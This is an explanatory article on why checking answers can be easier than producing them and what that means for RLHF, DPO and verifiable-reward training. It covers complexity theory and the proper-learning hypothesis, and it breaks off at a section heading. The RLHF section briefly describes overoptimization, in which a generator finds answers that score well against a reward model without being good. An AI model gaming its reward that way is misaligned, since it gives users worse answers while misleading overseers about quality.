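# When checking answers is easier than producing them, and what that buys fine-tuning

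## What it means for checking to be easier than producing

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, and this difference is called the generation-verification gap. Sudoku is a standard example. A solver has to fill the empty cells of a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9, and usually tries and abandons many candidates. A checker only has to compare the filled grid with the printed clues and look for repeated digits in the 27 rows, columns and boxes.

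The generator (or policy) is the model that produces an answer to a prompt. The verifier is anything that scores or accepts answers, such as a program, a proof checker, a person or another language model. The difference in difficulty between producing and checking answers matters for fine-tuning, the stage after pretraining in which developers turn a model that continues text into one that answers requests well. Developers can give the model good answers to imitate, or they can first obtain a verifier and then train the generator to produce answers it scores highly. The second method is more complicated but often gives a better model. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues argue that the best available explanation for this advantage is that checking answers is easier than producing them.

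### Three meanings of "easier"

"Easier" sometimes means needing less computation. Every known method for solving large sudoku-like puzzles can need a number of steps that grows very quickly with the size of the grid, while the number of steps needed to check a solution grows slowly. People who build training tasks take advantage of this difference. *RLVE* (2025) describes environments based on problems such as finding a Hamiltonian path, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. The designers write a short program to check answers and don't need to write a slow solver.

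Checking can also be easier in the sense that it takes fewer examples to learn. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. To learn to judge routes, a learner needs some comparisons in which a route that reaches the goal without crossing a wall beats one that does not. Learning to walk the maze takes far more data, because the comparisons must show the best direction at every cell.

Learning theory can compare checking with producing by the number of candidates a learner must choose from for each. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) shows that if a finite set H of candidate verifiers for step-by-step reasoning contains a correct one, then (1/ε)(log|H| + log(1/δ)) training problems are enough to find a verifier with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Doubling the number of candidates adds only a fixed number of problems, but an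 exponentially large set requires many. So it matters whether one assumes a small set of possible scoring rules or a small set of possible generators. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025), by Joshi and colleagues, compares these two assumptions. The two sets can differ greatly in size. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) constructs a family of tasks in which the right action depends on a bit that is scrambled in the observation. Any set of policies that covers the family must be exponentially large, because a policy has to contain the unscrambling rule, but a two-dimensional class of scoring functions covers the whole family.

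The last meaning compares a model's measured accuracy at checking answers with its own or another model's accuracy at producing them. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define "verifier gain" in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* as the share of correct answers among those the verifier accepts, minus the share of correct answers among everything the generator produces. If a generator gets 40% of problems right, and 70% of the answers that pass the verifier are right, the gain is 30 points. The gain depends on both the pair of models and the set of problems, so a different pair can have a different gain on the same task.

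A task can have one of these advantages without the others. Take sudoku with the rules written into two programs, a solver and a checker. Neither program learns from examples, so they don't differ in how much data they need, but the solver does far more computation. If a language model already solves every puzzle in a test, a verifier cannot raise its accuracy either, even though checking still takes less computation than solving. The maze is the opposite case, because a standard search finds a route with little computation, visiting each cell at most once, but learning to judge routes takes far fewer examples than learning to walk them. Learning a verifier can even require fewer examples but more computation. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) notes that the method of Joshi and colleagues provably learns the verifier but is in general computationally intractable.

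It is less clear that checking is easier than producing for factual questions. Recalling the year of a minor treaty takes no long search, so checking the answer takes little less computation than producing it. But people can recognize facts they cannot recall, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) looks for the same pattern in language models. Earlier work that it discusses found no gap between checking and producing on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, and Lu and colleagues argue that checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as supplying it.

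### How the training methods work

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives textbook accounts of the main fine-tuning methods, the simplest of which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model to make each token (a word or piece of a word) in those answers more probable, given the text before it. The training data includes no examples of what to avoid.

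A reward model starts from comparisons. People, or another language model, see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then take a language model, replace its output layer with one that gives a single number, and fit that number r to the choices. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers, A and B, have equal scores, a judge has a 50% chance of preferring A, and if A scores 2 points higher, the chance is about 88%. The model is fitted to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A model fitted this way, with its own scoring output, is an explicit reward model.

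Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the pieces together in three steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a model on example answers, so that it responds to requests at all.
2. They fit a reward model to preferences between answers.
3. The generator samples answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable.

The third step normally includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, known as the reference model, because the reward model only approximates what people want. With enough optimization against the reward model, the generator finds answers that score well but aren't good. The score then climbs while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization.

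Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It reads a score off the generator itself:

r(answer) = β · log(probability under the generator / probability under the reference model),

where β sets how closely the generator should stay to the reference. DPO puts this score into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the generator until the recorded preferences become probable. The score is an implicit reward model. One training run on the preference pairs replaces the second and third steps of RLHF.

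In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each answer, for instance by comparing it with an answer key or running tests on code. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to turn these scores into updates. The generator writes a group of answers to one prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer then gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The environments in *RLVE* therefore adjust their difficulty as the model improves.

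A verifier is also useful without training the generator. In best-of-N sampling, the generator writes N answers and the user gets the one the verifier ranks highest. Rejection sampling adds a step in which developers fine-tune the model on the top-ranked answers. Lambert reports that successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

Offline training uses a set of answers fixed before training starts. In online training, the model samples new answers as it learns, and something scores them. SFT and ordinary DPO are offline, while RLHF and RLVR are online. But DPO also has an online form, in which the current model writes many answers, a reward model ranks them, and the best and worst become a new preference pair. The source of the data can therefore change while the update rule stays the same.

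Training recipes combine these methods. Tülu 3, openly documented in 2024, used about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts. By 2026, according to Lambert, several developers were training separate specialists with SFT and reinforcement learning, then combining their skills in a single model. The single model learns from the specialists' feedback on its own outputs.

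### Why the two-stage route is puzzling

RLHF and DPO can start from the same comparisons. RLHF first trains a reward model on them, but information theory implies that this step cannot add information beyond what the comparisons contain.

The relevant result is the data-processing inequality. Let X be what people actually prefer, D the recorded comparisons, and Z the trained model. If training has access to X only through D, then

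I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. There are two ways to split what D and Z together reveal about X:

I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z).

The second term on the left is the information Z adds for someone who already has D. It is zero because training combined D only with random numbers. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

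Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source tests in which online, two-stage RLHF beats training the generator directly on preference comparisons, as DPO does, and they find the same in their own experiments. Lambert agrees that the two-stage route is ahead but describes DPO as only "a hair behind", and notes that developers of leading models still use it extensively because it is simple. Yet the two-stage route has a longer chain, from preferences to comparisons to reward model to generator, and each link can only lose information. Sampling fresh answers from the generator adds no information about people's preferences, because the labels come from a reward model trained only on those comparisons. By this reasoning the direct route should do at least as well, and Swamy and colleagues prove that under idealized assumptions the two routes end at the same model.

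RLVR doesn't pose this puzzle, because a test suite or proof checker is a signal S from outside the data. Li and colleagues show that such a signal raises the ceiling to I(X; D) + I(X; S | D), where the second term is the information the checker adds to what the data provides. Without an outside signal, repeated training can go badly wrong. When they repeatedly trained a judge model on its own verdicts about a fixed set of answers, it accepted fewer each round until it rejected nearly everything. The inequality rules out systematic improvement in this case, but it doesn't predict a collapse that severe, since it also allows performance to stay the same.

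Reward models can outperform DPO without logical contradiction, even when they are fitted to the same data that DPO could have used directly. The inequality limits what training can extract from data but leaves open how close any method comes to that limit, and DPO may fall further short. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) stress that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. In one of their examples, a model learns to predict text made of two prime numbers followed by their product. Once it has seen the primes, it only has to multiply. If the product comes first, the model has to factor it, and no known practical method can do this for large primes, even though the information is identical in both orders. Their other example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play from the rules of a game and no human data. *Are We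 Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) discusses a related measure, predictive V-information, under which computation can create usable information for a limited observer.

These arguments show that the detour through a verifier could help, but not why it does. Swamy and colleagues favor an explanation based on data rather than computation. They propose that a simple verifier is easier to learn from a limited set of comparisons than a complicated generator, and that training against that verifier restricts the search to generators that do well under simple verifiers.

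### Wei's verifier's law

A broader idea about checking has had more public attention. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei names five conditions for such a task:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
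- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check tracks true quality closely.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond pass or fail.

Wei's examples of tasks that are much quicker to check than to do include sudoku, building a website like Instagram, and answering questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark where finding an answer can require visiting hundreds of web pages. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) supports the last example by counting tool calls. On most of the search tasks it examines, checking a proposed answer took fewer calls than finding one, and the difference grew as the tasks got harder.

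For other tasks, checking is no easier than producing. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one's own. Sometimes checking is harder. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

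Preparation can make a task easier to check. With an answer key, checking a competition problem is trivial, and a good set of tests saves a reviewer from reading code line by line. But a check may certify less than it seems to. A layperson can quickly see whether a website works, but not whether it is secure. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* points out that certifying code as free of security flaws can require a full audit. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies such one-sided checks, where failing one is evidence that an answer is wrong, but passing them all means only that no failure they cover turned up.

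The "law" is a conjecture. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. But Wei also remarks that it would be hard for a benchmark without the first four properties to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, which weakens the evidence considerably. A better illustration is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the best. It has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, which meets all five conditions. Wei expects every solvable problem of that kind to be solved within a few years.

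Wei's conjecture is about which tasks developers can train models to do well, and it doesn't strictly require checking to be easier than producing. A computer adds 900-digit numbers instantly, so a developer can score millions of attempted sums and train on the results, even though checking a sum is no easier than computing it. Swamy and colleagues make a narrower claim, which compares two ways of training a generator from the same set of preferences. Their claim could be true of summarization, where Wei's first condition fails because readers disagree about which summary is better. Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the other. The success of RLVR in mathematics supports Wei's conjecture, but the answer key there adds outside information, so this success does little to explain why a reward model helps when it is trained only on the comparisons that DPO also had.

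## Complexity theory on finding and checking

The best-known version of the idea that checking is easier than producing comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. One standard example is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which researchers have also used to test reward models. On a map of towns with roads between some of them, a Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip along the roads that visits every town exactly once.

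Checking a proposed tour takes one pass through its list of towns. The checker confirms that a road joins each town to the next and the last to the first, and that every town appears exactly once. Finding a tour can be much harder. Twenty towns allow about 6 × 10^16 round trips, and adding a twenty-first multiplies that number by 20. Clever methods skip most of them, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every large map.

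"Fast" here means in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Does this map have a Hamiltonian cycle?" is in NP because the tour is the proof. The definition doesn't require such proofs for "no" answers, and nobody knows of a kind of short, easily checked proof that works for every map without a tour.

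Every question in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the proof and work out the answer alone. The P versus NP problem is whether every question in NP is also in P, meaning that any question with quickly checkable proofs can also be solved quickly. Hamiltonian cycle is one of the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every other problem in NP. Even if that method only answered yes or no, it could be used to find a tour when one exists, by erasing roads one at a time and restoring any road whose removal changed the answer to "no". The roads left at the end would form a tour.

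Kurt Gödel raised a version of this question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article, Gödel considered a machine that could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps. Such a machine could take over all of mathematicians' mental work on yes-or-no questions. Mathematical proofs fit the definition of NP well because a formal proof is easy to check line by line, however long it took to find.

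P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* on the blog Computational Complexity. Like most experts, Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP. Scott Aaronson put the probability at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

### Wentworth's objection

P ≠ NP would mean that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Many people treat it as support for a general rule that checking is easier than producing. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a forum post that no such rule follows, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

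Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Producing one is trivial, since a program that prints a single word and ends will do. But no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. To see why, suppose a program H could do this. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D then loops forever if H reports "halts", and stops if H reports "loops". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H reports about it, so H is wrong about D and therefore cannot exist.

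A checker could run the program and wait, and if the program stops, the question is settled. But a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or run forever.

One commenter pointed out that part of the dispute comes from the word "producing". In the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the producer receives a particular map and has to find a tour of it. In Wentworth's example, the producer receives nothing and may write any halting program, while the checker must handle any program it is given. The example is therefore a fair counterexample to a rule about all tasks, but it doesn't contradict the relation between P and NP.

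### Asking for a clearer answer

Another commenter compared the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If a worker makes a twelve-inch pile, anyone can see that it is tall enough. Checking a pile that is barely taller than six inches would require precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means, but the customer can ask for more sand instead of settling that case.

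The same reply works for programs. Suppose a contractor promises a program that halts, but delivers one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts only if it finds one. The customer can refuse it and ask for a program without loops or recursive calls. The customer can easily check that a program has neither, and any such program is certain to halt.

In effect, the customer is asking for a proof along with the answer, as the definition of NP requires. This can make checking much faster. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes, but a customer who receives only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the contractor must also supply the primes, the customer can check the answer with one multiplication and two primality tests, all of which are fast.

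Under this policy, the customer also rejects correct answers that come without a simple justification. This hardly matters if the customer will accept any program that halts. It matters more if the customer needs a program that does something complicated, and every program that does it is hard to analyze.

Wentworth's main response was that the answer may come from someone trying to fool the checker. Sending back unclear answers doesn't help against a wrong answer that looks clear. To be safe, the checker has to be right about every input an adversary might choose, which is far more demanding than being right about one ordinary input. By the same reasoning, Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. The commenter answered that nobody could write a paper to that standard either, and that a meaningful chance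 of catching fraud is enough for delegating work.

The disagreement can be stated more precisely for computer security. A specific flaw in a program is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, because a working attack proves that it exists. Confirming that a program has no flaws means ruling out every possible attack. "This program has a flaw" therefore resembles an NP question, with the attack as the proof, while "this program has no flaws" resembles the claim that a map has no Hamiltonian cycle. The commenter wanted AI systems to help by finding flaws for people to confirm. A third participant asked where this would end, since each repair removes one known flaw but doesn't assure the customer that the rest of the code is safe.

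Wentworth and the commenter also disagreed about what the lack of good counterexamples meant. The commenter had looked at entries from a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behavior, found the behavior fairly easy to recognize once it was explained, and asked for a case where even the explanation is hard to check. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. That worry is reasonable, but it applies less to software, where someone can carry out the alleged attack and see whether it works, than to work that offers no comparable test.

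### Criteria that nobody has written down

In a later exchange, Wentworth argued that most practical problems are outside NP, and gave choosing a refrigerator as an example. For that choice to be in NP, a shopper would need a precise, quickly computable test that a refrigerator passes only if it is the best option by the shopper's own long-term values. Wentworth could not write such a test even with a perfect simulation of the shopper, because what people say they want and what they choose can differ from what they value in the long run. A formal proof that one refrigerator is best would not help either, since the shopper could not tell whether the proof's assumptions about those values were right.

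A commenter agreed that the shopper cannot check the choice but thought that complexity theory was the wrong way to describe the difficulty. Experts believe that counting the ways to make a logical formula true is harder than the problems in NP, yet anyone can describe a method, which is to try every combination of true and false and count the ones that work. The only obstacle is the amount of computation. Nobody can describe a method for choosing the best refrigerator, even with unlimited computation. If someone did write down a quick formula for how good a refrigerator is, the shopper could easily solve the problem by scoring every model in the store and buying the best one, which would put the task in P.

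The commenter's distinction seems right, and it also applies to Wentworth's example of buying software. A customer who outsources part of an app gets back a lot of code and wants to know whether it does what it should and is secure. Formal verification tools can prove that code meets a specification, but the customer first has to write the specification, which can take as much work as writing the code. A proof may also rest on assumptions that a security expert would doubt. Faster computers would speed up the proof, but the customer would still have to work out what to put in the specification.

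In other cases from the exchange, people have a clear criterion but lack the evidence to apply it. Wentworth imagined a product made of parts from 100 workers, in which a single bad part ruins the whole. If the product fails, a worker may not be able to tell whether their own part was at fault without an expensive investigation, even though everyone agrees on what a working part is.

People judge many things without a written criterion. One participant in a related discussion noted that anyone can tell whether a water bottle leaks without knowing how to make one. Wentworth replied with the example of a desk and screen that put the user's neck at a slightly awkward angle. The user adjusts without noticing, and the pain comes hours later with no obvious cause. A buyer who selects on the properties that are easy to check may get an object that fails on the others.

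RLHF relies on people's ability to judge answers without a formula. Learning a reward model from comparisons removes the need to write down the criterion, but the comparisons reflect only what the judges noticed. For example, if judges try each desk for five minutes, no amount of training on their choices will reveal which desk causes neck pain.

### When many answers are correct

The number of correct answers also affects how producing compares with checking. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this with idealized generators and verifiers that never make mistakes. Suppose first that a question has exactly one correct answer. Anyone with a perfect generator can build a perfect verifier by generating the answer and comparing it with the one under review. (If the answer can take several forms, such as 1/2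 and 0.5, the verifier must also recognize that they are equivalent.) Checking is then no harder than producing, apart from the comparison. But someone with only a perfect verifier may have to try an exponential number of candidates before one passes.

With many correct answers, a perfect generator no longer gives a verifier. It supplies one correct answer, and a different answer may be correct too. Meanwhile producing gets easier. Let S be the set of possible answers and A the set of correct ones. If a generator draws answers at random from S and submits each to a perfect verifier, it needs on average

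|S| / |A|

draws to find a correct one. With one correct answer among a million candidates, that is a million draws, and with half of them correct it is two.

Chandak and colleagues compare finding an answer to hitting a dartboard, and checking answers to drawing the board's exact edge. A larger board is easier to hit, but its edge may still be difficult to draw. For example, it is easy to write a program that clearly halts, but no general method can determine whether any given program halts. Similarly, a programmer can stick to techniques they understand, while a reviewer has to follow whatever techniques the programmer chose.

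A simple rule can still separate a large set of correct answers from the wrong ones, though. Half of all whole numbers are odd, and you can tell whether a number is odd from its last digit. The share of answers that are correct determines how likely a random guess is to succeed, but the difficulty of checking depends on how simple the rule for telling right from wrong is. An essay prompt has a huge number of acceptable answers, and no one has found a simple rule for recognizing them.

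### From worst cases to trained models

P and NP describe how running time grows on a problem's hardest inputs as those inputs become arbitrarily large. Running time in practice can be very different. Fortnow points out on the blog Computational Complexity that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. Even if P ≠ NP, solvers and neural networks can still do well on the problems people care about.

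A result from October 2026 shows how large the difference can be. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of short conditions, takes exponential time in the number of variables. Anthropic refuted it in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and OpenAI published a refutation too. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every combination of values on inputs below 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store an input large enough to benefit from the algorithm.

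Hard problems can also have many easy cases. If a map has at least three towns and each town has roads to more than half of the others, a Hamiltonian cycle exists and a simple algorithm can find one quickly. A model trained mostly on such maps might produce these cycles about as reliably as it checks them, even if P ≠ NP.

The formula |S| / |A| also overestimates how many attempts a trained model needs, because it assumes uniform guessing, while training has concentrated the model's guesses where correct answers are likely. A model that gives a correct answer 20% of the time needs five attempts on average, whether there are a thousand possible answers or 10^100. How much a verifier can add depends on this success rate, which has to be measured.

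P and NP also leave out how many examples a learner needs. The explanation Swamy and colleagues favor for reward models' success is about learning from limited data, so even a proof that P = NP would not refute it.

Complexity theory compares the best possible algorithms for finding and checking, but a trained model may use neither. A model that can solve a problem with one correct answer could check a proposed answer by solving the problem again and comparing, but it won't necessarily do so when asked for a verdict. When Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen models on two benchmarks, the models checked answers about as accurately as they produced them, and the smaller models were worse at checking. However, a model got credit for checking only if it judged every option for a question correctly. If a model is right about each of ten options 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it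 gets credit on only about 60% of questions.

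## Theory: when learning a reward first can beat learning from preferences directly

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, RLHF and DPO produce the same generator. Any real advantage of one method over the other must therefore come from a condition that fails in practice.

### Why the two routes can meet

Both methods use the Bradley-Terry formula given earlier,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

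where r is an answer's score. Once RLHF has fitted r, it trains the generator to earn high scores while keeping its answers varied. The simplest version of the proof leaves out the reference model and measures variety by entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. The generator with the best sum of average score and entropy gives each answer the probability

P(answer) = e^(r(answer)) / Z,

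where Z is the total of e^r over all possible answers to the prompt. This generator is the soft-optimal policy for r. It favors high-scoring answers but doesn't always pick the top one.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Judges prefer A to B three times in four, and B to C three times in four. Since σ(z) equals 3/4 when e^z = 3, the reward model has to score A above B, and B above C, by ln 3 each. Only differences in reward matter, so we can set r(C) = 0, which gives r(B) = ln 3 and r(A) = 2 ln 3. The values of e^r are then 9, 3 and 1, which add up to 13, so RLHF ends at probabilities of 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13.

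The direct route uses the logarithm of each answer's probability as its score. With that score, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

For this to equal 3/4, A must be three times as likely as B, and B must be three times as likely as C. The only probabilities that fit are again 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13.

The general proof has the same structure. Swamy and colleagues assume that the reward model can represent exactly those functions that are log-probabilities under some available generator. Reward learning and direct training then search the same set of functions for the best fit to the same comparisons, so they find the same function if there is only one best fit. The reward RLHF learns for each answer is therefore the answer's log-probability under the directly trained generator. Reinforcement learning turns this reward back into probabilities and recovers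 that generator.

The result holds for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible answers. It also doesn't require the Bradley-Terry formula to describe people's preferences correctly. If most judges preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could reproduce all three majorities, but both routes would produce the same compromise.

With a reference model, the soft-optimal policy is proportional to P_ref(answer) · e^(r(answer)/β). If β = 1 and the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%, multiplying these by 9, 3 and 1 and rescaling gives 60%, 20% and 20%. DPO gets the same result, because dividing these probabilities by the reference model's gives 3, 1 and 1/3, so the implicit rewards are ln 3 apart, as the comparisons require. The proof for this case also assumes that the model can represent the best-fitting generator of all possible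 generators.

Swamy and colleagues also prove an equivalence for learning from example answers. A method called SPIN treats each example as the winner of a comparison and a fresh sample from the model as the loser. In a simple linear version, SPIN's average update is the same as SFT's. The samples contribute nothing on average because their part of the update is equivalent to giving every answer the same reward.

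Real training meets these conditions only roughly. A reward model built from the generator's own network doesn't cover exactly the same functions as the generator, and reinforcement learning doesn't reach the exact optimum. But Swamy and colleagues still found that the two-stage route did better in experiments that stayed close to the theorem's conditions, so they looked for an explanation in how much data each route needs.

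### The proper-learning hypothesis

An older argument for learning rewards assumes that there are far fewer candidate reward functions than policies, so choosing among them takes fewer examples. This doesn't work for language models, since a reward model and a generator built from the same network have about the same number of candidates. Swamy and colleagues point out that large networks often learn a simple function from fewer examples than a complicated one, even though they can represent both. Researchers have proposed several reasons, including that gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights.

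The hypothesis needs two things to be true:

- The reward behind people's preferences is simpler than the soft-optimal policy for that reward.
- The reward model learns simpler functions from fewer examples.

If so, fitting the reward model amounts to searching a small set of simple rewards, and reinforcement learning then computes the soft-optimal policy for the chosen reward. The procedure therefore considers only policies that are soft-optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all the policies the network can represent. Swamy and colleagues call the restricted search "proper" learning, a term from statistical learning theory. Improper learning, which searches a larger set than the one known to contain the target, can save computation but may need more examples.

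The maze from earlier shows how the restriction could help. Suppose the maze has 400 cells, and the routes in the comparisons pass through 150 of them. The comparisons give DPO no direct evidence about where to turn in the other 250, and many generators that fit the data perfectly would produce routes into dead ends there. But the rule "reach the goal without crossing a wall" applies everywhere. Once a reward model learns it, reinforcement learning can try routes through the 250 cells and score them, which replaces missing comparisons with computation. This only works if the reward model recognizes walls in cells it hasn't seen. That also requires generalization, but it may be easier than guessing the right turn.

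Theorem 3.1 in the paper makes part of this precise. Let R_sim be any subset of the possible rewards, and let Π(R_sim) be the set of generators that are soft-optimal for a reward in R_sim. The theorem compares RLHF, with its reward model restricted to R_sim, with a method that fits a generator directly to the comparisons but may only choose from Π(R_sim). The two methods produce the same generator under two assumptions:

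- The generator's network can represent the soft-optimal policy for the fitted reward exactly.
- The implicit reward of the directly fitted generator is itself in R_sim.

The proof is by contradiction. If the directly fitted generator explained the comparisons better than RLHF's generator, its implicit reward would fit them better than RLHF's reward, which is already the best fit in R_sim.

The proof never uses the simplicity of the rewards in R_sim, so the theorem shows only which generators RLHF searches. The claim that this search needs fewer comparisons remains a hypothesis. The second assumption is also stronger than it looks. A soft-optimal generator's log-probability is r − ln Z, which can be complicated even when r is simple, because Z sums e^r over every possible answer. But ln Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of every comparison, and a weaker assumption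 would probably be enough.

### Why an implicit reward can be as hard to learn as the policy

An obvious objection to this hypothesis is that every reward has a soft-optimal policy and every policy has an implicit reward. If each can be converted into the other, it is unclear why one would be harder to learn.

Swamy and colleagues answer that the conversion is easy in one direction and hard in the other. A generator writes one token at a time, so it needs a value for each possible next token. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a Q-function. In the soft-optimal case,

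Q(next token) = ln (total of e^r over all complete answers that continue from that token).

Suppose an answer has two tokens, first X or Y and then 1 or 2, and that e^r, where r is the reward, is 9 for X1, 1 for X2, and 3 for both Y1 and Y2. A reward model only needs these four scores. To choose the first token, the generator has to sum e^r over the possible endings, which gives 10 for X and 6 for Y, so it should choose X with probability 10/16. These sums are easy, but the number of possible endings grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

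A generator's raw outputs for the next token are its Q-values, up to a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. Converting between a policy and its Q-function therefore takes only a logarithm or an exponential, but deriving either of them from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. DPO's implicit reward consists of the generator's token probabilities, so DPO has to learn the Q-function from the comparisons. RLHF can instead learn the reward from the comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to find the Q-function.

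*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reference model makes DPO's target even more complicated, because the value of an unfinished answer then depends on how the reference model would be likely to finish it. This happens even when the reward is very simple.

This is a good reason to expect DPO's target to be more complex, but nobody has measured the complexity of either target in a large language model. Swamy and colleagues suggest doing so by studying the internal circuits of reward models and generators. The argument is also about learning the exact implicit reward, which is more demanding than ranking answers correctly. Researchers have since proved that an implicit reward model can rank answers correctly without being able to generate correct ones.

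### How many examples each target needs

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* proves that a small set of candidate rewards can save data, in a setting where the learner sees only correct example answers. Its algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate rule about which answers are correct. For every question it does the following:

1. It gives the answer with the most total weight among the rules that accept it.
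2. It sees one correct answer, and discards every rule that rejects that answer.
3. It doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the answer it gave itself.

These updates never increase the total weight, but every mistake doubles the weight of the true rule. The number of mistakes therefore cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules. With a million candidate rules, the algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many correct answers each question has.

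Maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT, can fail even with only two candidate rules for which answers are correct. Suppose one rule accepts only "0" for every question, and the other accepts both "0" and "1". The first rule is the true one, so all the training examples are "0", which fits both rules. A generator that answers "0" to the training questions and "1" to all others has the highest possible likelihood on the training examples, but it is wrong on every new question.

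The same example shows that learning a verifier first isn't always safe. A learner that chose the lenient rule and then optimized its answers against it could also answer "1". A comparison in which "0" beats "1" would be evidence against the lenient rule, so preference data can supply the information about bad answers that correct examples lack.

Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO on an artificial task with two-token answers. Each token has d numerical features, but the reward for the first token depends on only k of them. A reward model can exploit this by fitting only a few features. DPO cannot, because its value for the first token also includes what might come second, which can involve all d features. Ignoring constants, the squared error in predicted score differences after n comparisons is at most (k log d)/n for the reward model and at least d/n for DPO.

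With d = 1,000 and k = 10, DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons as learning a reward first to reach the same error. But Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which a fine-tuned reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. At 5%, k is 50 and the ratio drops to about three, which constant factors could easily change.

The proven advantage also depends on a method that searches over combinations of features, which is slow when there are many. That method achieves the (k log d)/n rate, but for a fast method, Shi and colleagues prove only an error of about √((k log d)/n). Their lower bound on DPO's error applies once n is at least around d², and at that size the fast method's guarantee is no better than d/n. The theorem covers only two-token answers.

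They also trained GPT-2 models with 774 million parameters on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. As the theory predicts, explicit reward models did better than DPO's implicit ones as the amount of data shrank.

### When a model cannot express the truth

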